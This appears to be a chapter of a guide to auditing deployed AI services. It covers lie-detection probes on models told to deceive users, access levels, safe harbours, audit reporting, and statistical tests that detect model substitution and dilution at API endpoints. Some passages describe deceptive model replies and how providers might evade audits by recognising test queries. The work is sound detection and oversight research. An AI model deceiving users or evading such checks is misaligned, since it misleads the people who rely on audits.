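**Manipulated responses.** A company could cheat in a fairness audit by answering a query with the model's response to a different one. For example, an auditor might ask about a rejected applicant and receive the answer for a similar applicant whom the model approved. Goyal and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the probes detected this. AUROC is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection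 scores 1.

Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries or parameters they had, because a bare "yes" doesn't show which applicant it belongs to. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer closest to the output added a further 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing and the layer closest to the input added 0.05. Detection therefore depended on access, but even with all these gains the average was only about 0.69, which is far from reliable. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

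**Lies.** In the third task, a system prompt told a language model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

Most of the benefit of access came from showing the probe a single hidden layer, the one closest to the output, which raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it was trained on 3,000 transcripts. Full access helped much more on Mistral than on Gemma, because probes given only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma.

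These scores fell sharply when the researchers tried the same probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from a user with harmful intent. With full access and the most data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. An auditor who reports that a lie detector scored 0.99 should say which lies it was tested on.

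### The exchange rate between resources

Goyal and colleagues describe the trade-off between resources as an exchange rate. They draw curves through all the combinations of resources that give the same audit quality. If a curve connects a combination with little access and many queries to one with more access and fewer queries, the auditor can make up for less access with more queries. This isn't possible if no number of queries would give the same quality.

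The average results for lie detection show how steep the rate can be:

| AUROC | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data did not quite make up for one missing layer, except with Mistral, where more data could compensate. For fairness gaps, access helped so little that an auditor could give it up and ask for more queries instead. This is useful in negotiations because a company that refuses to reveal a model's internals may still agree to raise a limit on requests or pay for computing time.

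The rates themselves may not apply to a frontier service. The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input, had fewer than 1,000 parameters, and had no router, system prompt or safety classifier. The largest fairness probes were more than 200 times bigger than the models they audited, but no auditor could build a probe even as large as a frontier model. The lie-detection task used real language models, but the researchers ran them directly and tested only one audit goal. Other auditing methods might also perform better with the same resources.

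The reasoning behind the results probably carries over. An auditor should ask for more queries if outputs define the quantity of interest, but needs something harder to fake if the company could fake the outputs. An outside auditor of a closed model usually gets text and perhaps log probabilities, so the top row of the table applies.

### What each level of assurance allows an auditor to conclude

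A reader also needs to know how much confidence a given kind of access supports. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies, but the levels are also useful for checking claims about a single service.

| Level | Typical length and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions through an API, control over safety classifiers, some internal information | Standard tests of this system found no glaring problems | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
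| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more; some model internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
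| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

Testing a chatbot from an ordinary account does not meet even AAL-1, which requires some non-public information and the ability to switch safety classifiers on and off. Such an audit can still find real problems, but if it finds none, that is weaker evidence than the same result at AAL-1, where auditors still take most of the company's statements on trust. Below AAL-2, auditors do not check that the model they tested is the one the company deployed.

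Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can be wrong about the whole even when it is right about the part it examined. One cause is "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. In the example of the invented assistant, a thorough and favourable audit of model A would provide no evidence about C.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the two highest levels cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible.

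Companies currently give their deepest access to a few evaluators they choose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's published principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Most other auditors must use the same apps and endpoints as customers, unless the law lets them demand more access.

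### Terms of service and safe harbours

Even black-box access comes with restrictions. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) created simulated users with different locations, beliefs and social circumstances to find out whether health chatbots answer different kinds of patients differently. Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing in the browser. The API was easier to use, but testing through it could miss personalization based on a user's account, cookies or past conversations. The researchers also could not always reset a browser session to a clean state, so they could not tell why two answers differed.

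Courts and lawyers generally treat breaking a website's terms as a civil matter, but Gorijavolu and colleagues note that a company may still close accounts, block addresses or sue. A safe harbour is a promise not to take such action against researchers who follow agreed rules. The brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection of this kind. In July 2023, many prominent AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but Stanford HAI's page on the brief describes their follow-through as uneven.

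Several proposals would close this gap. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) offers legal wording that developers can adopt, a standard form for reporting flaws, and a plan for a centre that would pass each report to every affected company. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to protect researchers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, since a suspension alone can end an audit. The protection would cover only researchers who disclose flaws responsibly and do not misuse sensitive data, and it could not free both the developer and the auditor from liability for the same harm. Developers could make such promises without waiting for a new law.

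Auditors already have some legal protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects organizations with security researchers, launched a safe harbour for AI testing. Organizations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms, and to support researchers if third parties make claims against them. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the framework is voluntary and also covers research on safety and other unexpected behaviour. OpenAI invites good-faith hackers to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws", but this invitation may not cover fairness audits.

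The HackerOne safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopting organization owns or controls. If the company behind the invented assistant adopted it, the auditor would still need to check the terms for model A's endpoint, which another company might run. Getting permission can also make an audit less reliable, because an auditor who has to register test accounts shows the company which requests to treat with special care.

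### What a report must say about its access

Readers can judge an audit only if they know what the auditors could see. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for reporting this and other details of the audit. An audit card covers six topics: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors should also give their reasons, assumptions and limitations for each choice.

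The card should record whether the auditors had black-box, grey-box or white-box access, which documents they received, what the company withheld, and how much time and computing power they had. It should also list what would make the results out of date, such as further training or a change to a system component.

Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025. Only seven stated the auditors' access or other resources, three described how the auditors were chosen or their conflicts of interest, and none stated what would make the findings obsolete. Only two of the 21 governance frameworks they checked called for disclosure of access and resources. Reports may have improved since then. A completed card doesn't prove that its contents are true, but it gives readers specific claims to check.

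A scope statement for a small outside audit of the invented assistant could look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the assistant give harmful answers to questions about combining medicines? |
| System | The public web version, from 2 to 13 November 2026. The company publishes no version number. |
| Access | Black-box, through ten ordinary paid accounts. The company provided no log probabilities, system prompts, logs or routing records. This is below AAL-1. |
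| Separate tests | The auditors queried model A through its own endpoint and ran a downloaded copy of model B. Either may differ from the version inside the assistant. |
| Resources | Two auditors worked for two weeks and sent 10,000 single questions, which pharmacists had written. |
| Permission | The company allowed automated testing in writing, so it knew which accounts belonged to the auditors. |
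| Not covered | Other topics, longer conversations, the mobile app and the safety classifiers on their own. The auditors do not know whether further models answer requests. |
| Main assumption | The service handled these questions as it would handle the same questions from other users. |
| Interests | A consumer group chose and paid the auditors, who have no financial ties to the company. |
| Expiry | The findings lapse after 90 days, or earlier if the company changes a model, the routing rule, the system prompt or a safety classifier. |

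The 90-day limit exists because the company could change any of these parts without telling the auditors. The statement allows them to report a rate of harmful answers on this one topic for the assistant as a whole, but not for each model inside it, because they do not know which model wrote each answer.

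## Testing whether an endpoint runs the model it names

An auditor who sends questions to model A's endpoint has only the provider's word that the answers come from A. The provider could save money by serving a smaller model under A's name, or by storing A's weights at lower precision. Model substitution means serving a different or altered model under the requested model's name, and dilution means doing so for only a fraction of requests. Statistical tests can detect both if the auditor has a reference model, which is a copy of A known to be genuine.

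### A choice between two hypotheses

One answer rarely settles the matter. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. The auditor therefore collects many answers from the reference model and many from the endpoint, with the same prompts and settings, and chooses between two hypotheses:

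- H₀: the endpoint's answers come from the reference model's distribution.
- H₁: they come from a different distribution.

The auditor rejects H₀ only if the two sets of answers differ more than chance would plausibly explain. The significance level is the probability of rejecting H₀ when it is true, and auditors usually set it at 5%. Power is the probability of rejecting H₀ when the endpoint's model differs from the one it names. A test with low power passes most endpoints that run a substitute, so an auditor who finds no difference should report which substitutes the test could have caught, and how often.

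### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference between the two sources with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

P is the reference model's distribution and Q is the endpoint's. Independent draws from P are written p and p′, and independent draws from Q are written q and q′. Each draw is a prompt and an answer. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two draws are, and E is the average over all possible draws. The first two terms measure how similar each source's answers are to one another, and the last measures how similar they are to the other source's answers. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

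The kernel that worked best compares two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token, and it gives answers to different prompts a score of zero. Two different distributions can in principle have an MMD of zero under this kernel, but it needs far fewer samples than kernels that are guaranteed to distinguish any two distributions given enough data.

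With N answers from each source, the auditor estimates the MMD as

(S_P + S_Q) / (N(N − 1)) − 2S_PQ / N²

where S_P is the sum of k over all ordered pairs of different reference answers, S_Q is the same sum for the endpoint's answers, and S_PQ is the sum over all pairs with one answer from each source. To judge whether the estimate is large, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups at random, recalculate, and repeat this many times. If the real estimate exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor rejects H₀ at the 5% level.

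Suppose the genuine model says "yes" to a prompt half the time and a substitute says "yes" 90% of the time. Let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. Two genuine answers match 50% of the time, two substitute answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and a genuine answer matches a substitute answer 50% of the time. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32.

In simulations with an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that ran at reduced precision or carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. Commercial endpoints often return characters without the token boundaries, and the test is weaker on characters. Gao and colleagues report these figures for an endpoint that claims to serve Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

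| What actually answers | Power |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini or OLMo 7B (other developers' models) | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B (the previous version) | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (a larger sibling) | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a watermark | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights | 7% |

The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, run by nine providers in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11 (35%). At their 1% significance level, chance alone would explain fewer than one. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Perplexity's answers varied less than the genuine model's, but a change of settings could also cause that, so the results don't show that Perplexity used another model.

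One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that no provider learned of the results before publication. The 35% figure describes the market in 2024, and the endpoints have had more than two years to change since then.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Model Equality Testing sends the same prompt about ten times. Few ordinary users do this, so a provider could notice the test. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, but the auditor must run the genuine model locally, so it works only for open-weight models.

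For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy, then scores all 101 with the local copy. At each position in an answer, the local copy ranks every possible next token from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear, so a predictable answer scores low. The percentile r of the endpoint's answer is the share of the 100 local answers that score lower than it, so if 70 do, r is 0.70. The formula for r breaks ties at random.

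If the endpoint is honest, its answer is one more draw from the same model and is equally likely to land anywhere among the 100. Over many prompts, the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor checks this with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts, r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest percentile, and the sum runs from i = 1 to n. The values (2i − 1)/(2n) are evenly spaced, so ω² grows as the percentiles bunch together.

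Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts and simulated providers that substituted anything from none to all of their answers. They averaged the power over all these rates and compared it with that of the MMD test, giving both the same number of queries:

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
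| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

A test that flagged endpoints at random 5% of the time would score 0.05, so neither test reliably detects 8-bit versions. The rank-based test scored much higher, from 0.86 to 0.90, when the provider had added a hidden prompt that disabled the model's safety training.

The rank-based test is also unaffected by some harmless differences. One provider's Mistral endpoint failed the MMD test every time because it left out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD test flagged the endpoint 21% of the time, close to the rank-based test's 19%.

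### How dilution hides a substitute

Let e be the fraction of answers that come from the substitute, and R the substitute's distribution. The endpoint's distribution is then Q = (1 − e)P + eR, which gives

Q − P = e(R − P)

The gap between endpoint and reference is e times as large as under full substitution. Gao and colleagues define the MMD as a squared distance, so the MMD is multiplied by e². In the yes-or-no example, an endpoint with 10% dilution returns "yes" 54% of the time, and the MMD is 0.0032, compared with 0.32 under full substitution.

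Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers. To see a gap one tenth as large, the auditor needs about 100 times as many answers, so the sample grows roughly as 1/e². If the auditor knows how often the genuine model says "yes", the number of queries for a two-sided test at 5% significance and 80% power is about

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

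where p₀ is the genuine model's rate of "yes" answers and p₁ is the endpoint's. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the chosen significance and power.

| Share substituted | Endpoint says "yes" | Queries needed | Queries if each answer revealed its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | about 10 | 1 |
| 10% | 54% | about 1,200 | 29 |
| 2% | 50.8% | about 31,000 | 149 |

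The last column is for a hypothetical auditor who can tell with certainty which model wrote each answer. This auditor needs only one substituted answer to detect dilution, and the chance of seeing at least one in n queries is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. For 10% dilution, that chance passes 95% at 29 queries, about one fortieth of the number needed to reach the lower 80% target in the column beside it.

The estimate of 1,200 queries also applies only if the auditor already knows the genuine model's rate. That is a reasonable assumption for an open-weight model, which the auditor can run thousands of times. An auditor who had to measure both rates with equal samples would need about 2,450 answers from each source.

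### IRIS and partial substitution

No auditor can attribute every answer to a model with certainty, but some prompts identify the model more reliably than others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test in which the auditor asks an endpoint for random output, such as a string of coin flips or eight random digits. Language models are bad at randomness, and different models have different biases.

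Before the audit, they collect labelled answers from the claimed model and from possible substitutes. They train a classifier on 179 features of these answers, including how often each symbol appears and how long its runs are. An answer counts as a "tell" if the classifier gives it a low enough probability of coming from the claimed model. Suppose the genuine model produces tells at a rate a, the substitute at a rate q, and the endpoint under audit at a rate f. Since f = (1 − e)a + eq, the auditor can solve for the fraction substituted:

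e = (f − a) / (q − a)

For example, if tells make up 1% of the genuine model's answers, 61% of the substitute's and 13% of the endpoint's, then the substitute is producing (13 − 1)/(61 − 1), or 20%, of the endpoint's answers. Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test don't estimate this share.

IRIS can also avoid the 1/e² growth in queries. If the genuine model almost never produces tells, a single tell is strong evidence, and the auditor needs about ln(1/δ)/(eq) queries, where δ is the acceptable chance of missing the dilution. With e = 0.1, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the auditor needs about 60 queries. If the genuine model often produces tells too, the auditor has to compare rates, and the number of queries again grows as 1/e².

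The researchers simulated dilution by mixing real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter. For a typical pair of models, dilution of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% took roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries to detect, so halving the dilution doubled the number of queries needed. Dilution counted as detected when a diluted batch looked more suspicious than an honest one at least 95% of the time, which is easier than meeting a fixed false-alarm rate. The version for real audits fixes the honest tell rate in advance, and the number of queries it needs grows as 1/e². With 80 queries, it caught 30% dilution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

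Those figures cover 218 of the 272 pairs. The researchers excluded the other 54 because the two models' answers were too similar. This often happened because the models were closely related, such as two from the Qwen3 family. A smaller model from the same family is also a tempting substitute for a provider.

Auditors can use IRIS without knowing the substitute in advance. When the researchers left the substitute out of the training data, average power fell only from 85% to 78%, although the test could then give only a lower bound on the fraction substituted. IRIS also detects differences other than substitution. In a comparison of providers selling the same open-weight model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which the researchers attributed to differences in precision and software.

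### AgentProv and services that return only actions

Some endpoints return no text to compare. AI agents call tools, such as functions that send an email or create a calendar entry, and a service may return only the call. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests which tool a model chooses.

Each of the 20 templates gives the model a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools equally suited to it. The auditor shuffles the tools each time and keeps their descriptions similar in length, so that the choice depends on the model rather than the layout. The auditor sends each template 50 times to the endpoint and 50 times to the reference, and records the share of answers from each that use each tool. The test statistic is the sum of the squared differences between the endpoint's shares and the reference's. This is the MMD again, with a kernel that equals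 1 when two answers to the same template use the same tool. A full audit takes 1,000 queries to the endpoint and usually costs less than a dollar.

AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models, and raised no false alarms when the researchers compared each model with itself. Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test also separated all 630 pairs, but AgentProv raised fewer false alarms when models were given hidden instructions. The researchers tested five small models with each of three system prompts: a single space, a short sentence, and about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. They left the weights unchanged, so any alarm in these 15 trials was false. Model Equality Testing raised ten (67%), the rank-based test eight (53%) and AgentProv one (7%). With only 15 trials, AgentProv's true rate could be as high as 32% at the 95% confidence level.

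AgentProv also works for closed models when the developer's official endpoint can serve as the reference. It distinguished nine OpenAI models from one another and found no difference between those models on OpenAI's own endpoints and the same models on OpenRouter.

AgentProv is much weaker against dilution. When GPT-4o mini answered half of the requests in place of GPT-4o, it did not detect the substitution. The arithmetic above predicts this, since substituting half of the answers should reduce the statistic to a quarter of its full value. After subtracting the background level, the measured statistic fell to 29%. With GPT-5.4 mini in place of GPT-5.4, the provider could substitute 60% of the answers and still pass.

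### The study of unofficial resellers

Unofficial resellers serve people who can't buy access to a model from its developer in their country, or who are put off by the price. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services "shadow APIs" and found 17 of them in use in 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints.

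Their main tool was LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to the closest model in a library. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Another three matched the right model but were unusually far from it. The researchers also tested LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three of which ran the model they named. It wrongly flagged 3% of cases with the correct model and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-positive rate, 24 endpoints running the correct models would produce fewer than one failure on average, so classifier errors are unlikely to explain all 11.

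The 11 failures are not equally damning, however:

| Model on sale | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |

In four cases, the endpoint matched a small open-weight model from another developer, which is the substitution a customer would fear most. The other seven matched a different model from the same developer. Two of these matched the larger, more expensive version of the advertised model. A reseller would lose money on that substitution, so a classifier error or a routing mistake seems more likely than fraud.

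Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat a match as support for substitution rather than proof. They use "deceptive" to describe a mismatch between the advertisement and the evidence, and don't claim to know the reseller's intent. They also don't extend the 45.83% figure to the 14 services they didn't test.

An endpoint can pass an identity check and still perform worse than the official one. All three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints matched the right model, but each answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own endpoint. The researchers suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model could reason before answering.

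### Innocent causes of a mismatch

Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the endpoint's answers differ from the reference model's. The provider may still be running the genuine model, because several ordinary practices also change a model's answers.

Numerical noise is one reason a test can flag a genuine model. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. When Zhu and colleagues ran three genuine models on a different type of graphics processor, the rank-based test flagged them 6% to 9% of the time and the MMD test 8% to 14%, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

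Reduced precision is harder to classify. Lowering the precision of a model with 70 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts its size in memory from about 140 gigabytes to 35. Whether the result is still "the same model" depends on the definition. Gao and colleagues accepted full and 16-bit precision and counted anything else as a deviation, while a later test also accepts 8-bit weights. The auditor should decide which precisions to accept before testing, and state in the report both that decision and whether the provider disclosed the precision.

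Wang and colleagues scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter and found that 44% departed from the model's official prompt format, and that some of these added hidden system prompts. According to *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), services that pass requests on to other companies' models may silently drop part of a long conversation or cut an answer short. With instructions added or part of the conversation missing, the genuine model would be answering a different prompt from the one the auditor sent.

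These causes can make a rejection almost useless as evidence. If an auditor initially sees a 10% chance of substitution and uses a test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, a rejection raises that chance to 64%. If hidden instructions push the false-alarm rate to 67%, as they did for Model Equality Testing in the trial by Wang and colleagues, a rejection raises it to only 12%.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with this by widening H₀ to include honest variation. The auditor runs the genuine open-weight model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations, with different temperatures, repetition penalties, system prompts and precisions. The threshold for an alarm is high enough that none of these configurations would trigger it more than about 5% of the time. Each answer from the endpoint gets a score:

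z = (surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Surprisal is the negative log probability of the answer under the claimed model, so an unlikely answer has a high surprisal. The test first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch average closest to zero. This largely cancels changes that affect every answer, such as a different temperature setting. The test then counts the answers that still score above 3. A substitute's answers are more likely to remain outliers because they make up only part of the batch.

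On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% dilution, its power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. It caught one older Qwen model 69% of the time when a third party served it, but never when the developer's own platform did. With the same broad H₀, number of requests and dilution, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test had no power. The researchers had to adapt both tests to this setting, so the original designers might get better results, but given the dilution arithmetic, 200 requests also seem too few for tests of this kind.

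After a rejection, an auditor can narrow down the cause before accusing anyone. Testing the reference model against itself on different hardware shows how much noise to expect. The token counts described earlier for identifying anonymous models can reveal hidden instructions, which make the endpoint report more tokens than the auditor sent. The auditor can also ask the provider about its precision and default settings. Until these checks rule out other explanations, the auditor should report only that the endpoint's answers differ from the reference model's.

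### Where software tests fail

Cai and colleagues tested several detection methods against providers trying to evade them. Statistical tests on text took many queries and failed when the substitution was subtle. Methods that used log probabilities failed because numerical noise makes even a genuine model's values vary from run to run. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary of these experiments, a trained text classifier could not identify reduced-precision versions, and providers could also escape detection by substituting only some answers at random. Cai and colleagues call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommend proof from the hardware instead.

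That verdict does not hold for full substitution, because several tests now detect a completely different model almost every time for a dollar or less. IRIS and API-TAIL have also made dilution easier to detect. The verdict still holds for 8-bit versions, closely related models and very low rates of dilution.

Providers may also try to defeat the test. A provider that recognizes an audit can treat those requests better than everyone else's, and one that knows the questions in advance can prepare a substitute model to answer them. Requests for random digits are easier to recognize than ordinary questions, so Zhu and colleagues designed their test to work on ordinary user questions, but they did not try it against a provider that knows how the test works. Wang and colleagues found that a substitute trained to imitate another model's tool choices passed the test on templates it had trained on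 and failed on new ones, so auditors should keep some of their questions private and replace them often.

### When there is no reference copy

All these tests need genuine answers from the named model for comparison. The auditor can generate as many as needed for an open-weight model, such as B in the invented assistant. For a closed model like A, the auditor can check a reseller against the developer's official endpoint, but can't check the developer this way, because any change at the official endpoint would also change the reference. Comparing an endpoint's current answers with its past ones can show that something changed, but not whether the past answers came from the named model.

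This comparison is not possible for a non-public model like C, because H₀ would refer to a distribution that nobody outside the company has seen. If the company said that C handles certain legal questions, an auditor could collect thousands of answers to such questions but would have no output known to come from C to test them against.

A non-public model is somewhat easier to detect when it is the substitute. If a provider sold access to A but secretly used C for some answers, the auditor could compare the endpoint's answers with genuine answers from A and might find a difference, as IRIS did with substitutes missing from its library. The auditor would then know that the answers didn't all come from A's usual distribution, but not what else was producing them.

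Even this isn't possible with the assistant itself. The company never claimed that A writes every answer, so a difference from A could come from the 18% that B writes. The auditor could build a reference by mixing answers from A and B, but the routing rule and the system prompt are secret, and a wrong guess about either could easily cause a larger mismatch than C's 2% share would.

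## Checking for unannounced changes

An audit's findings can become outdated as soon as the company changes the service. Companies announce only some of these changes, so to know whether the findings still hold, an auditor has to read the company's notices and keep testing the service.

### What a fixed model name covers

A service's answers can change because of new weights, new hidden instructions, a retrained safety classifier, a new routing rule, or new serving software, which changes how the machines compute and pick each token.

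An AI service can change even if its model name stays the same. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the weights or configuration behind a Claude model ID, but it can still change the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. It tells customers that if a stable model starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes a 2023 promise by the company that for dated model names "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". Newer names such as GPT-6 Sol have no date, so the promise may not apply to them. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, on 25 September 2026 the company fixed a fault that had weakened image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who use images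 to rerun their evaluations.

Some model names are pointers that the provider can move to a different version. OpenAI moved "chat-latest" to a new model four times between June and November 2026. The name "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the latest dated version of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version. In apps, the provider can also change a model's behavior without changing its name. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record that in January 2026 the company changed the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant by rewriting its system prompt.

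| What changes | Example | Does a fixed Claude model ID rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | Yes |
| Hidden instructions | GPT-5.2 Instant, January 2026 | Not in apps, where the company writes them |
| Safety classifier | Fable 5's biology classifier, August 2026 | No |
| Routing | Claude Sonnet 4, August 2025 | No |
| Serving software | GPT-6 Sol's image fault, September 2026 | No |

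### One name, several channels

Companies often sell a model through several channels, and a change may not reach them all at once. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on 6 August 2026 in the Claude apps and on its own API platform. Its help page lists Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry as "to follow", without dates. Until the update reached Bedrock, Fable 5 could answer a question about a lab result through Anthropic's API while the same question was blocked on Bedrock.

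If the old classifier blocked 200 of an auditor's 1,000 health questions, and the 85% reduction that Anthropic measured applied to these questions, the new classifier would block 30. One auditor would report a block rate of 3% on Anthropic's platform, and another would report 20% on Bedrock for the same model on the same day. Both would be right, so a finding should include the channel as well as the model and the date.

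Auditors also need to watch more than one page of notices. Anthropic announced the classifier update in a blog post on 7 August, but as of 4 September the August entries in its *Release notes* for the Claude apps did not mention it.

### Changes that companies explained afterwards

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in routing and serving software that made Claude's answers worse. The first began on 5 August and initially sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The second sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, a compiler bug, could drop the most likely token from consideration.

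The misrouting also varied by channel. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. At these rates, an auditor who sent 100 separate requests would have had a 55% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once through Anthropic's API in early August, 16% on Bedrock when misrouting there peaked, and less than 0.1% on Vertex AI. An auditor who did reach a wrong server might not have noticed one slightly worse answer.

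Routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it. Some users therefore had much worse service than average, while others saw nothing wrong. An auditor who keeps one conversation open could land in either group, so auditors should start fresh conversations from several accounts.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problem. The company says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. It has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems.

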